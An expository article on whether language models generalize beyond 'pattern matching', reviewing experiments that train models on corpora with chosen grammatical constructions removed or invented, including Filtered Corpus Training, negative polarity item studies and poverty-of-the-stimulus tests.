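# Training language models on filtered or synthetic corpora to test claims about generalization

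## What pattern-matching explanations claim and how a controlled corpus can test them

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on very large language models. Researchers disagree about what a model learns from its training text. It may learn rules that apply to new cases, or it may store a huge number of passages and word associations and produce output that only looks as if it came from rules. People who favour the second explanation often say "it is only pattern matching".

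Developers of large commercial models rarely disclose their training text, so an outsider who tests such a model cannot tell whether the answers were in it. Some researchers therefore train their own models on text whose contents they control. They use either a filtered corpus, which is natural text with every instance of some chosen thing removed, or a synthetic corpus, which is text produced by a program or another model. If the model then succeeds at something its corpus contained no examples of, it cannot have done so by remembering examples. What else this success rules out depends on what "only pattern matching" means, and people have used the phrase in several ways.

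### Tokens, parameters and training

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 receives as "met", "aph" and "ysics". Given a sequence of tokens, the model uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. The training software feeds in a sequence from the corpus, compares the prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After billions of such steps, the predictions are very good. This process is called next-token prediction, and the long first phase of training, which applies it to a broad corpus, is called pretraining.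 Meta trained the largest version of Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens.

Pretraining trains a model to continue text, whether or not the continuation is true or useful. Developers then train it further on other objectives, a phase called post-training. In one common method, people rank alternative responses, a separate model learns to predict the rankings, and developers use its scores to adjust the original model's parameters. Post-training matters to this dispute because it adds more examples, and outsiders usually know as little about these as about the rest of the training data.

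When a language model trained on much of the web answers an examination question correctly, it may have learned the subject, or it may have seen the question and its answer together on a web page. In 1981 Ned Block imagined an extreme case of the second possibility, a machine now known as Blockhead, whose builders had stored in advance a sensible reply to anything someone might say to it. Blockhead passes for an intelligent adult but only looks up its replies. Millière and Buckner take seriously the possibility that GPT-4 achieves many of its feats in much this way, because neural networks can memorize a great deal. In experiments with randomly labelled data, where no principle connects question and answer, networks have retrieved the right labels for millions of items.

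Researchers call the presence of test questions in the training text contamination. The usual remedy is to write new questions, but Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deflating Deflationism*, a critique of arguments that debunk talk of minds in language models, that a new question may be a slight variation on an old one. For example, changing the names in a well-known psychology puzzle changes the wording but leaves the puzzle the same. They call the question of how much novelty is enough a murky theoretical one, and think that anyone who explains a success by contamination ought to have an answer to it.

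### Four claims that go by one name

A deflationary account explains a model's behaviour by attributing less ability to the model than the behaviour suggests. Four such accounts are called pattern matching, and they differ considerably in what they rule out.

The retrieval claim is the closest to Blockhead. It holds that the model reproduces stored training text, perhaps lightly edited. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, defends a related view, that what language models are good at is "universal approximate retrieval", a word-by-word reconstruction of likely completions. When GPT-4 did modestly better than earlier models on planning problems, his group wanted to know whether it was planning or retrieving from a larger corpus, and he proposed to find out by making retrieval less effective. This is the right sort of test because, if the retrieval claim were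 true, a model could not solve a problem when neither its answer nor any near variant of it was in the training text.

Language models do retrieve plenty of memorized text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that models in the Llama 2 family had memorized passages of *The Great Gatsby*, that the risk of extracting such text was higher in the larger models, and that searching for near-copies revealed memorized text that searching for exact copies missed. But limits on storage capacity count against retrieval as a general account of what models do. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings of bits. These strings follow no rule, so a model must have stored whatever it can predict about them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.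 Other estimates are similar, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model that Morris and colleagues mention, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, could store 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per token, which is far too little to hold its whole corpus.

This is an average, so a model could still store some passages whole. *The Great Gatsby* has roughly 270,000 characters. At eight bits each, with no compression, it would fill less than a ten-thousandth of that capacity. The arithmetic therefore rules out the claim that everything is retrieval, but not the possibility that the model retrieved its answer to a particular famous question. The arithmetic also involves some extrapolation, since the largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters.

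According to the surface-statistics claim, a model relies on statistics about which words occur near each other, rather than on stored text, and does not represent the structure of a sentence or the state of what the sentence describes. The best-known statement of this claim is in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender et al., 2021), which describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to the probabilities of how they combine and "without any reference to meaning". The paper adds that the generated text is not based on any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind.

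The argument behind this appeared a year earlier in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), which imagines two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands, typing messages to each other through an undersea cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot visit the islands, but he is very good at detecting statistical patterns. In time he predicts B's replies so well that he cuts the cable and answers in B's place. He handles small talk easily. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so he sends the kind of compliment B used to send after similar messages, and A, who assumes a person wrote it, reads meaning into it. Later, a bear attacks A, who has a few sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, and O can offer nothing useful.

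Bender and Koller conclude that a system with access only to linguistic form cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey with it. They accept that models learn a good deal of grammatical structure, such as subject-verb agreement, so showing that a model has learned a grammatical rule does not refute them. No experiment with a training corpus could show that a model's words stand in the right relation to somebody's intentions, either. But they also predict that O, the text-only learner in their thought experiment, will eventually use language differently from someone who can connect words to the world. To the objection that enough text might prevent this, they reply that people constantly form new things to say, so O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of message and reply. This assumes that memorizing pairs is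 the only way to learn fitting replies from text. A controlled corpus can test that assumption by showing whether a model trained only on text gets beyond the pairs in it.

As an empirical thesis about co-occurrence, the surface-statistics claim predicts that a model will fail where word associations favour the wrong answer, and that it will contain no usable record of the situation a text describes. The claim has had some clear successes. In an experiment cited by Bender and Koller, Niven and Kao tested BERT, a 2018 Google model that had done unreasonably well on a test of argument comprehension. They added negated versions of the test items so that telltale words no longer went with one answer more than the other, and BERT fell back to chance. The weakness persisted in later models. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) reports that simple classifiers that count short word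 sequences can predict the right answers on some benchmarks, and that several families of language models did better on the questions those classifiers got right. This evidence is moderate, and too uneven across datasets to be the whole explanation of the models' performance.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks in which familiar word statistics and the content of the instructions favour different outputs. In one task, models wrote stories under three conditions. The first prompt asked for an ordinary English story. The second listed letter pairs that are rare in English but still asked for an ordinary story. The third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If models produce these pairs merely because they appear in the prompt, the second and third conditions should give similar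 results. The median share of rare pairs in GPT-4o's stories was zero in the first condition, 0.2 per cent in the second and 57 per cent in the third. Llama, the only model tested that had no instruction training, showed no reliable difference between the second and third conditions.

This is decent evidence against the crudest version of the claim, but Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge a limit, which is that they did not train the models. They searched eight large corpora for nineteen telltale strings from their prompts and answers and found almost nothing, which makes exposure unlikely but does not rule it out. A defender of the claim could also say that following an instruction to use a list is itself a common pattern in text.

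That last retort leads to the coverage claim, probably the most interesting of the four, on which a model succeeds only where its training data held closely similar cases. It permits a good deal of flexible recombination. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, complain that people usually diagnose pattern matching after the event, and they supply a definition that works beforehand. Take a task with three input symbols and one output, where the output depends on the first two symbols only through some intermediate value:

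f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

A learner has access only to inputs and outputs, not to f₁ or f₂. If the training data contain "A B 1", "C D 1" and "A B 2", and the outputs for "A B 1" and "C D 1" agree, then "A B" and "C D" have behaved alike in the one context they share. A learner may therefore predict that "C D 2", which is not in the training data, has the same output as "A B 2". More generally, two fragments are functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k distinct contexts in the data and their outputs agree in all of them. The k-coverage of the training set is the set of inputs that can be reached from a training example through a chain of swaps between equivalent fragments. Pattern matching is defined as generalization within this coverage, so success outside it requires some other mechanism.

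Chang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on such a task with 50 symbols and 10,000 examples. Among covered test items, the models learned those with more shared contexts sooner, and accuracy on those with few still lagged after very long training. So one shared context is enough for an item to count as covered, but often too little for the model to learn it. On uncovered items, accuracy stayed at chance, one in fifty, however long training continued. This is little evidence for the coverage claim, because the two functions were random tables and each uncovered item required an entry that had never appeared, which no learner could have inferred. Chang and colleagues appropriately use these items as a control group. Testing the coverage claim requires a task with a real rule that extends past the covered cases.

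In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), models had to apply chains of functions to strings. On a set of tasks where different chains were not interchangeable, models that gave the answer directly scored zero on new chains. This fits the coverage claim that models succeed only on cases similar to their training data. But models that wrote out each intermediate result were nearly perfect, which refutes the claim if a case is a whole problem. A defender may say that a case is a single step, and that every step was familiar. That defense is reasonable if the defender adopts it before seeing the result, since the claim can be tested only once someone has defined what counts as a similar case.

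The remaining claim, that a model is "only pattern matching", is applied to any behaviour, and no outcome would count against it. Aaronson, in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, mocks such claims as a religion of "Justaism", in which the model is "justa" next-token predictor or "justa" gigantic autocomplete. As a description, the claim may be true. Zimmerman and colleagues concede that if patterns at any level of abstraction count, then essentially everything their models did was pattern matching. Millière and Buckner use the term Redescription Fallacy for inferring from such a description that the model cannot do something. They compare it to arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it consists of hammers striking strings. In their view, the critic needs evidence that a system of this kind is incapable of carrying out the process in question.

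Even a very broad notion of pattern matching can be tested. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes that people and language models both reason by relating a problem to stored patterns at various levels of abstraction. If this is right, irrelevant details of a problem should affect the answers of both humans and models, and neither should treat two problems of the same logical form in quite the same way. Answers that depended only on logical form would count against the proposal.

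### What a result can do for an account, and what it cannot

The difference between a restricted and an unrestricted claim shows up clearly in a small calculation. The numbers are invented. Somebody has trained a model on a corpus without a single instance of some construction and is about to test the model on it. There are two hypotheses, that the model has learned the rule and that a restricted deflationary claim is true, and they start at even odds, 0.5 each. A model that has learned the rule will probably pass, so give success a probability of 0.8 on that hypothesis. The deflationary claim says that a model without examples should fail, so give it 0.05, leaving a little room for luck. The model passes. By Bayes' theorem the probability that it learned the rule is now

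(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.40 / 0.425 ≈ 0.94.

If it had failed, the same formula with 0.2 and 0.95 in place of 0.8 and 0.05 would have lowered the probability of the rule to about 0.17 and raised that of the deflationary claim to 0.83. Failure could have supported the deflationary claim because success would count against it.

Now suppose the deflationary hypothesis is the unrestricted claim. Its defender says that a good pattern matcher would pass such a test, and so also gives success a probability of 0.8. After a pass, the probability of each hypothesis is 0.40 / 0.80, or 0.5, the same as before the test. If the model fails and the defender again adopts the rival hypothesis's probability, the result is 0.10 / 0.20, which is also 0.5, so neither outcome supports the claim. No other assignment would let both outcomes support it, because the probabilities of success and failure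 under any one hypothesis must add up to one, and raising one lowers the other. A defender who says after a pass that it was only to be expected, and would have said the same with equal confidence after a failure, has not assigned consistent probabilities.

Grzankowski and colleagues make the same point from the philosophy of explanation. Any output can be explained as matrix multiplication, or as the product of next-token training on a broad corpus, just as any human action can in principle be explained as matter in motion. Such accounts, in their words, "retrospectively explain everything while predicting nothing". They distinguish these accounts from the hypothesis that a model solves a given puzzle by superficial matching, which does predict something, for instance that small changes to the puzzle will break the performance. People often present the two together, which makes the accounts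 that predict nothing seem more credible than they should.

Bender and Koller consider translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no paired sentences. If such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, they write, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but the surprising consequence would be that accurate translation does not require understanding. This reply is legitimate for a thesis about meaning in their sense, and they make it openly. But it also means that bad translation can't support the thesis, because good translation would not have counted against it.

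Deflationists have a serious reply, that the burden of proof lies with whoever credits the model with more than pattern-matching. Comparative psychologists have worked this way for over a century. Under a rule known as Morgan's canon, they attribute an animal's clever behaviour to reflex or simple conditioning until an experiment rules those out. Millière and Buckner recommend treating language models the same way, with Blockhead-style lookup as the null hypothesis. This seems reasonable, given how much these models memorize. Grzankowski and colleagues lean the other way. They take the appearance of a mind as a defeasible reason to ascribe one, and place the burden on anyone who argues that a model's history makes understanding impossible. This disagreement is mostly about minds, however, and we can ask whether a model has learned a rule of grammar without settling it.

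In the calculation, a burden of proof is a lower starting probability for the rule. A pass multiplies the rule's odds by sixteen, the ratio of 0.8 to 0.05. If the rule starts at 0.1 instead of 0.5, a pass raises it to 0.64. If it starts at 0.01, a pass raises it to only 0.14, so a sceptic can fairly ask for another experiment, preferably one with different weaknesses. But the burden of proof cannot rescue an account for which the ratio is one, because a pass then leaves the odds unchanged. Morgan's canon works in psychology because experimenters can rule out reflex and conditioning, which they could not do with a null hypothesis that fits every conceivable result.

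The figure of 0.05 is also questionable, because it assumes that the filter removed all the excluded material. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of leakage, meaning that some excluded material remains in the corpus, and that with leakage the deflationary claim would also give success a probability of 0.8. Its overall probability for success is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.275, and a pass raises the probability of the rule explanation from 0.5 to 0.74 instead of 0.94. Much of the value of these experiments therefore depends on using search tools and parsers to check that the excluded material is gone.

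### Removing data and inventing data

Controlled-corpus experiments make one of two interventions. In a removal experiment, researchers delete whatever matches a filter from natural text and train a new model from random parameters on the rest. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) gives two current names for this practice, "controlled rearing" and "filtered corpus training". Jumelet's *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) has a chapter on the version that filters out grammatical constructions.

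Researchers usually decide what to filter by distinguishing direct from indirect evidence, a distinction taken from the study of how children learn to speak. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) traces it to Pearl and Mis. Direct evidence for a rule consists of examples of the construction being tested. Indirect evidence consists of other examples that still help a learner work out the rule. A test can use a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect, one grammatical and one not. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, use "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves", whose ungrammatical partner ends in "herself". A model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Direct evidence here would be other sentences in which a name comes between a subject and the reflexive pronoun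 that refers back to it. Indirect evidence might be "The adults noticed themselves", which has no name in between, or a sentence with no reflexive in which a clause separates a subject from its verb.

A filter that removes all the direct evidence and leaves only the indirect evidence is a fair test of the retrieval claim. If the model still prefers "themselves", it had no stored sentence of that kind to copy. The coverage claim is harder to refute, because a defender can say that the indirect evidence was similar enough. It may have been, but the defender has then granted that the model generalizes from one construction to another through something the two share, which is close to what many people would call learning a rule.

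The alternative is to generate the corpus with a program, so that researchers know every item in it and can hold back any combination. Millière and Buckner describe an early example, SCAN, which pairs commands such as "jump twice" with action sequences such as JUMP JUMP and reserves certain combinations or lengths for the test. Researchers can check that a given syntactic pattern is absent from SCAN's training data, which Millière and Buckner observe is next to impossible with gigantic natural corpora. Early neural networks did rather badly on SCAN, and later ones reached good to perfect scores, some with altered architectures or extra training examples. Other researchers have trained models entirely on lists of moves in a board game.

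Filtered text keeps the variety of real language, but the filter is only as good as its rules for recognizing the target. Researchers can know exactly what invented text contains, but it has less variety. Bender and Koller warn against assuming that an artificial task resembles natural language in its distribution, and a model's success in a tiny invented world may be partly due to the world's size. Both kinds of experiment usually use small models that are far less capable than frontier models, the most capable of their day.

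Deleting sentences also makes a corpus shorter and some words rarer. If the filter removes mostly long sentences, as a filter for complex constructions will, the average sentence length falls too. A model trained on the filtered corpus may therefore do worse because it lacked examples of the construction, or just because it had less text. The remedy is a matched control, a model trained identically except that a comparable part of the data, unrelated to the construction, was removed or changed.

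Dai and colleagues tested whether 60,000 particular sentences, about 2.5 per cent of a Wikipedia corpus, helped a model learn a given grammatical rule by removing them and training again. As a control, they matched each of these sentences with a random one of the same length and similar average word frequency, then removed the random set from a fresh copy of the corpus. Both new models started from the same random parameters as the original and were trained on the remaining data in the same order, so any difference between them comes from which sentences were removed. For all fifteen grammatical phenomena studied, removing the chosen sentences harmed performance more than removing the random ones.

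Suppose a model trained on the original corpus scores 90 per cent on a construction and one trained on the filtered corpus scores 70. Without a matched control, the whole 20-point drop would seem to come from removing the construction's examples. If the control scores 89, that is about right. If it scores 72, nearly all of the drop came from having less text, or less text of that sort, and removing the examples accounts for only two points. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024), a study of English passives, attributes a difference to the modification when models trained on the modified corpus differ consistently from models trained on the original. The difference must be consistent because two training runs on identical data can differ by chance, so one pair of models is weak evidence.

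How much an experiment needs the control depends on the question. If the aim is only to show that a model can pass a test without direct evidence, a passing result mostly suffices, provided it is compared with chance or, better, with a simple word-counting program trained on the same filtered text. That program would show whether surface statistics alone are enough to pass. The control is essential for measuring how much the missing examples contributed, or for showing that a model failed because they were missing. Experiments with invented corpora need a control too. The natural choice is a second corpus with the same vocabulary and lengths but with the relation under study scrambled, so that anything the model can still do must come from something other than that relation.

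## Removing a grammatical construction before training

The broadest experiment on removing grammatical constructions is Filtered Corpus Training, which Abhinav Patil and seven colleagues published in 2024. For each of fifteen grammatical phenomena, they trained models on text without the relevant construction and tested whether the models could still tell correct examples of it from incorrect ones. The models usually could, though less accurately than models trained on unfiltered text.

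### Fifteen filters and 160 models

The tests come from BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each. After choosing a construction, the researchers ran 3.05 million sentences (83 million tokens) of English Wikipedia through a parser, a program that labels each word's part of speech and its grammatical relations to other words. Each filter removes sentences whose labels match a pattern. The filters err on the side of deleting too much, because the aim is to ensure that the model never sees the construction.

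One BLiMP pair contrasts "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" with "A sketch of lights don't appear". The verb has to agree with "sketch", although "lights" is right next to it. The filter for this test removes any sentence in which a preposition attaches a second noun to a verb's subject. To use invented examples, it would delete "The keys to the cabinet are missing" and even "The keys to the doors are missing", where both nouns are plural and nothing could mislead a learner. It would keep "The keys are missing", and also "She lost the keys to the cabinet", where the phrase is an object. The remaining text therefore contains evidence that verbs agree with their subjects and that "the keys to the cabinet" is a phrase about keys, but no single sentence shows both.

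| Phenomenon | Minimal pair (right form / wrong form) | Sentences deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear | 18.50 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer / suffers | 2.76 |
| Agreement with regular and irregular plurals | This goose isn't / weren't bothering Edward | 11.29 |
| "Ever" and similar words after "only" | Only / Even Bill would ever complain | 0.09 |
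| The same words with negation | Those banks had not / really ever lied | 0.45 |
| The same words in questions | Should I ever join? / I should ever join | 0.01 |
| Superlative quantifiers | No man has revealed more than / at least 5 forks | 7.29 |
| Quantifiers after "there" | There aren't many / all lights darkening | 1.15 |
| Reflexive after a relative clause | Actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves / herself | 0.01 |
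| Reflexive in subject position | Tara thinks that she / herself sounded like Wayne | 1.54 |
| Reflexive across a clause boundary | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself | 0.44 |
| Reflexive at the front of a sentence | It's herself who Karen criticized / criticized Karen | 0.01 |
| Passives | Jeffrey's sons are insulted / smiled by Tina | 2.67 |
| Determiner, adjective and noun | Tracy praises those lucky guys / guy | 1.14 |
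| Determiner and noun | Craig explored that grocery store / stores | 0.47 |

The researchers then cut all sixteen corpora, the fifteen filtered ones and the full one, to 2.4 million sentences each. They trained two kinds of network on each corpus. A transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, has direct access to every earlier word. An LSTM, an older design, processes one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. The transformers had 67.1 million parameters and the LSTMs 68 million. The researchers trained each combination of corpus and network from five random starting points, for a total of 160 models. Guessing scores 50 per cent on minimal pairs.

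On the tests that matched their filters, the transformers scored 68.8 per cent on average and the LSTMs 66.7, which was 4.6 and 5.4 points lower than the same kinds of model trained on the full corpus. The average change over all 67 tests, most of which were unrelated to the filter, was close to zero. A general decline in text quality would have lowered scores on the unrelated tests too, so this result partly replaces a matched control. It does so only partly because the study did not include a comparison in which random sentences of the same length were removed, and the corpus without the "sketch of lights" construction had 4.2 per cent fewer tokens than the full one.

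The averages also hide large differences. On agreement across a prepositional phrase, the LSTMs lost 23.2 points and the transformers only 7.9. Dai and colleagues later retrained the same transformer on the full corpus and reported about 90 per cent on this test, so the filtered version must have scored about 82. That score is better than it looks because the nearer noun in these pairs always has the wrong number, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would score close to zero. But a model could pass by matching the verb to the first noun in the sentence, which requires no knowledge of how phrases are built.

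With "only", the order reversed, and the LSTMs lost 6.9 points while the transformers lost 29.3. Dai and colleagues' full-corpus transformers score 82 per cent on "only", which puts the filtered ones at roughly 53, close to chance. On "ever" in questions, the full-corpus transformers score 31 per cent. Wikipedia contains few questions, and the filter found only a few hundred sentences to delete. Since the transformers fail on this construction even with those sentences in the corpus, removing them can't show whether a model could learn it without them.

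The transformers predicted ordinary text better than the LSTMs, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 47.1 versus 53.6. But the two designs did not differ significantly in how much they lost from filtering. At least at this scale, the models that predicted text better did not generalize better to constructions removed from their training data.

Accuracy probably understates how much the deleted sentences contributed. Filtering usually narrowed the gap in probability between the right and wrong sentences, though the models often still chose correctly. Jumelet attributes the uneven losses to the size of the gap after training on the full corpus, since a model with a wide gap can lose part of it and still get the pair right.

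It is sometimes unclear which of the remaining sentences helped the models handle the removed construction. The helpful sentences are easy to guess for agreement, but Jumelet finds it much less clear what in the remaining text could have taught the restriction on "at least" and "at most" under negation, even though the models handled it. Dai and colleagues searched for such sentences with influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence affects a given prediction.

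### Unseen constructions and unseen words

Three of the fifteen filters, those for plurals, for determiners directly before nouns and for passives, delete the construction only where it occurs with words that BLiMP uses. For example, one of them removes "The goose is asleep" because "goose" is on the list, but keeps "The dog is asleep" if "dog" is not. It also keeps "He chased the goose", where "goose" is the object. A model trained on this corpus still gets many examples of subject-verb agreement, but to pass BLiMP's test it has to learn from other contexts that "goose" is singular and then treat it like other singular nouns.

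That is real generalization, and it refutes the idea that the model stored "goose isn't" as a unit. But it is transfer to a new word, which is consistent with the coverage claim because Chang, Park and colleagues' definition of pattern matching allows a learner to swap words that have behaved alike in many contexts. The filter for quantifiers after "there" also partly tests transfer to new words, because it removes only the five quantifiers that BLiMP uses.

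These tests include some of the easiest. Dai and colleagues' transformers score 94 per cent on determiners and 93 per cent on plurals when trained on the full corpus. An average that includes determiners and plurals probably overstates the models' ability to handle constructions they have never seen. Filters that delete a whole configuration, such as the one for "a sketch of lights", give better evidence.

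### Negative polarity items

The method began with a narrower study by Jumelet and four colleagues, published in 2021, on negative polarity items, which are words such as "any" and "ever". "Mary didn't eat any cookies" is grammatical, but "Mary ate any cookies" is not. These words can appear with negation, after "rarely" or "only", and in conditionals and questions.

Most semanticists think that the settings where "any" sounds right share a logical property called downward monotonicity, which means they allow an inference from a general term to a more specific one. For example, "Mary didn't eat cookies" implies that she didn't eat chocolate cookies, whereas "Mary ate cookies" doesn't tell us whether she ate chocolate ones. People's judgments of whether this inference is valid predict their judgments of whether "any" sounds right. Jumelet's group wanted to know whether language models learn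 the same connection or only learn which words tend to precede "any".

The researchers deleted every sentence containing any of 40 negative polarity items from a Wikipedia corpus of about 90 million tokens and trained five LSTMs on the rest. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations, to separate downward monotone settings from others. The probe was right 97 per cent of the time with models trained on the full corpus and 95 per cent with models trained on the filtered one. The models had therefore learned something like the category of downward monotone settings without training on the words that depend on it.

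Next, the group made nine corpora, each with negative polarity items such as "any" and "ever" removed from one setting. For adverbs, they deleted sentences like "Mary rarely ate any cookies" and kept "Mary rarely ate cookies". The resulting models were trained on "any" and "ever" in other settings, but not after adverbs like "rarely". They still mostly gave these words a higher probability there than in matching sentences where the words are ungrammatical, such as after "sometimes". Accuracy fell only slightly in all nine cases.

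The researchers also compared the probe's weights with the output weights that the network uses to turn activations into word probabilities. Each of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary has its own set of output weights, and the researchers ranked the words by how closely these resembled the probe's. In the full-corpus models, the median rank of the negative polarity items was 9. The internal signal that marks a setting as downward monotone is thus nearly the same one that makes "any" more probable. When negative polarity items had been removed from a setting before training, the match was slightly worse but still far better than chance, except for simple questions.

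This is more informative than a test score alone because it identifies a basis for the generalization, but it does not show that the models have mastered the logic. As Jumelet points out, they may have picked up some other property these settings share, and nobody tested whether they could draw the inferences about cookies.

### The poverty of the stimulus

Linguists were arguing about learning without examples long before language models existed. In 1965, Noam Chomsky put forward what became known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) set out its steps in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. A child has to find the correct rule among many that fit the sentences heard so far. Those sentences are finite, noisy and sometimes ambiguous, and they don't eliminate most of the wrong rules. Yet children reliably find the right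 one. The argument's conclusion is that children must have innate biases specific to language, because it is hard to see how a general-purpose learning method could find the right rule.

The standard example is the English yes/no question, which is formed by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. "The boy who is in the corner is smiling" becomes "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?" From simpler pairs, such as "The boy is smiling" and "Is the boy smiling?", a child might instead infer that the first auxiliary moves. Only questions with a relative clause inside the subject distinguish the two rules, and by one estimate they make up less than 0.1 per cent of the sentences adults address to children. Children nonetheless follow the main-clause rule consistently from the age of about four and a half.

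Opponents of the argument reply that other sentences contain indirect evidence that a general learner can use. A neural network with no built-in grammar is a natural test case, provided it gets no more words than a child does. Estimates of the number of words a child has heard by age five range from 6 million to 60 million. Yang and colleagues built corpora of 10, 30 and 50 million words, with about three-quarters of the words from transcribed speech, and another of 100 million words to represent early adolescence.

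The test suite, PoSH-Bench, has 4,500 minimal pairs covering four phenomena. The first is question formation. The second is islands, which are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot be moved out of. For example, "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is grammatical, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not. The third is binding, the rule that lets "herself" but not "himself" follow "The boy said the girl likes". The fourth is the contraction "wanna", which is possible in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

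A filter could identify direct evidence only for question formation and binding, where it made up 0.22 and 0.067 per cent of sentences respectively. Yang and colleagues removed these sentences. For comparison, they also made corpora with the same number of sentences but with the direct evidence restored at its natural rate. They checked 1,000 suspicious sentences for each phenomenon by hand and found that the filter had missed six examples for binding and none for question formation.

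They trained transformers with 30 and 111 million parameters, LSTMs, and a 5-gram baseline, which predicts each token from counts of what followed the previous four and cannot represent sentence structure. The table gives the percentage of pairs the models got right for the smallest corpus and for the largest one available in both versions.

| Phenomenon | Transformer, evidence removed, 10M | Transformer, evidence present, 10M | 5-gram, evidence removed, 10M | Transformer, evidence removed, 50M | Transformer, evidence present, 50M | 5-gram, evidence removed, 50M |
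|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 67.9 | 58.3 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 61.4 |
| Question formation | 55.7 | 55.0 | 60.7 | 53.8 | 54.1 | 56.9 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 53.4 | 45.3 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 43.1 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 64.9 | 77.4 | 84.9 | 75.2 | 74.6 |

The transformers were above chance on all four phenomena without direct evidence, even with 10 million words, as Yang and colleagues emphasize. This result means little for question formation, because the 5-gram model beat the transformer there at all three sizes of filtered corpus. The transformer could therefore have scored a few points above 50% without having learned structure. Most of its gain over chance came from pairs in which the man in the subject does something ("the man who did read the book"). When somebody does something to him ("the man who the boy did see"), the transformer was at or near chance.

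On "wanna", the baseline roughly tied with the transformer at 10 million words and beat it at 30 million. The example sentences are only five words long, so counts of short sequences can cover nearly all of each one. Such counts are also unreliable. At 50 million words, restoring the deleted sentences, which have no bearing on "wanna", lowered the 5-gram score from 74.6 per cent to 5.8 per cent.

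Binding is the better result, since the transformer scored 65 per cent while the baseline stayed below chance. But the transformer scored 80 per cent on pairs like "The boy said the girl likes herself", where the reflexive also matches the nearest noun, and only 50 per cent on pairs like "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself". On islands, it did well with "after seeing" and with clauses that begin with "whether", but scored below chance on questions out of a noun phrase that contains a relative clause.

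Direct evidence made no consistent difference. The transformers did somewhat better on question formation and "wanna" without it. Yang and colleagues suggest that deleting complicated questions simplified the remaining text and increased the share of questions with "wanna", but these explanations are untested. At the natural rate, the 50-million-word corpus contained about 14,000 questions that provided direct evidence, and including them did not measurably improve the transformer's performance.

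In earlier studies that Yang and colleagues cite, children improved with age on both questions and binding. Children up to four years and seven months old got 38 per cent of the questions right, and older ones, up to nearly six, got 80 per cent. On binding, accuracy rose from 57.5 per cent just after age four to 89.4 per cent just after age six. The transformer trained on 100 million words, with all direct evidence left in, scored 51.9 per cent on questions and 73.1 per cent on binding. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the children spoke or acted out sentences while the models compared probabilities. Still, the models did not improve at all on questions, where the children improved quickly.

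Yang and colleagues trained a transformer whose attention to earlier words followed the grammatical tree of each sentence. This built-in preference for structure did not close the gap either. The model did better on three general grammar benchmarks, but its gains on PoSH-Bench were small and mostly confined to questions and binding.

The results are mixed for Chomsky's argument. Those on islands and binding weaken the claim that a general learner cannot begin to learn from so little input. But these models' results on question formation, the case that made the argument famous, provide almost no evidence against it.

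### Where generalization fails

*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* describes an experiment that added sentences to a corpus instead of deleting them. The researchers took 675,000 Wikipedia sentences, about 16 million words, and inserted sentences containing invented words, called "wugs" after a nonsense word from a 1958 study of children. Because the wugs appeared nowhere else, the researchers knew exactly how often each one occurred in the training data. They inserted each training sentence up to 100 times and tested seven grammatical phenomena, including agreement and whether a verb takes an object.

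Suppose the test is whether the model prefers "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself". One group of models was trained on the correct test sentence itself. A second was trained on sentences with the same structure but different words, such as "wug is painting herself". A third was trained on sentences that reveal the wug's gender in some other way, such as "wug judges her work". The models learned from exact copies, at different speeds for different phenomena. But for some phenomena, they failed to learn from sentences that differed from the test sentence only in vocabulary, even after repeated exposure. Sentences with a different structure rarely helped.

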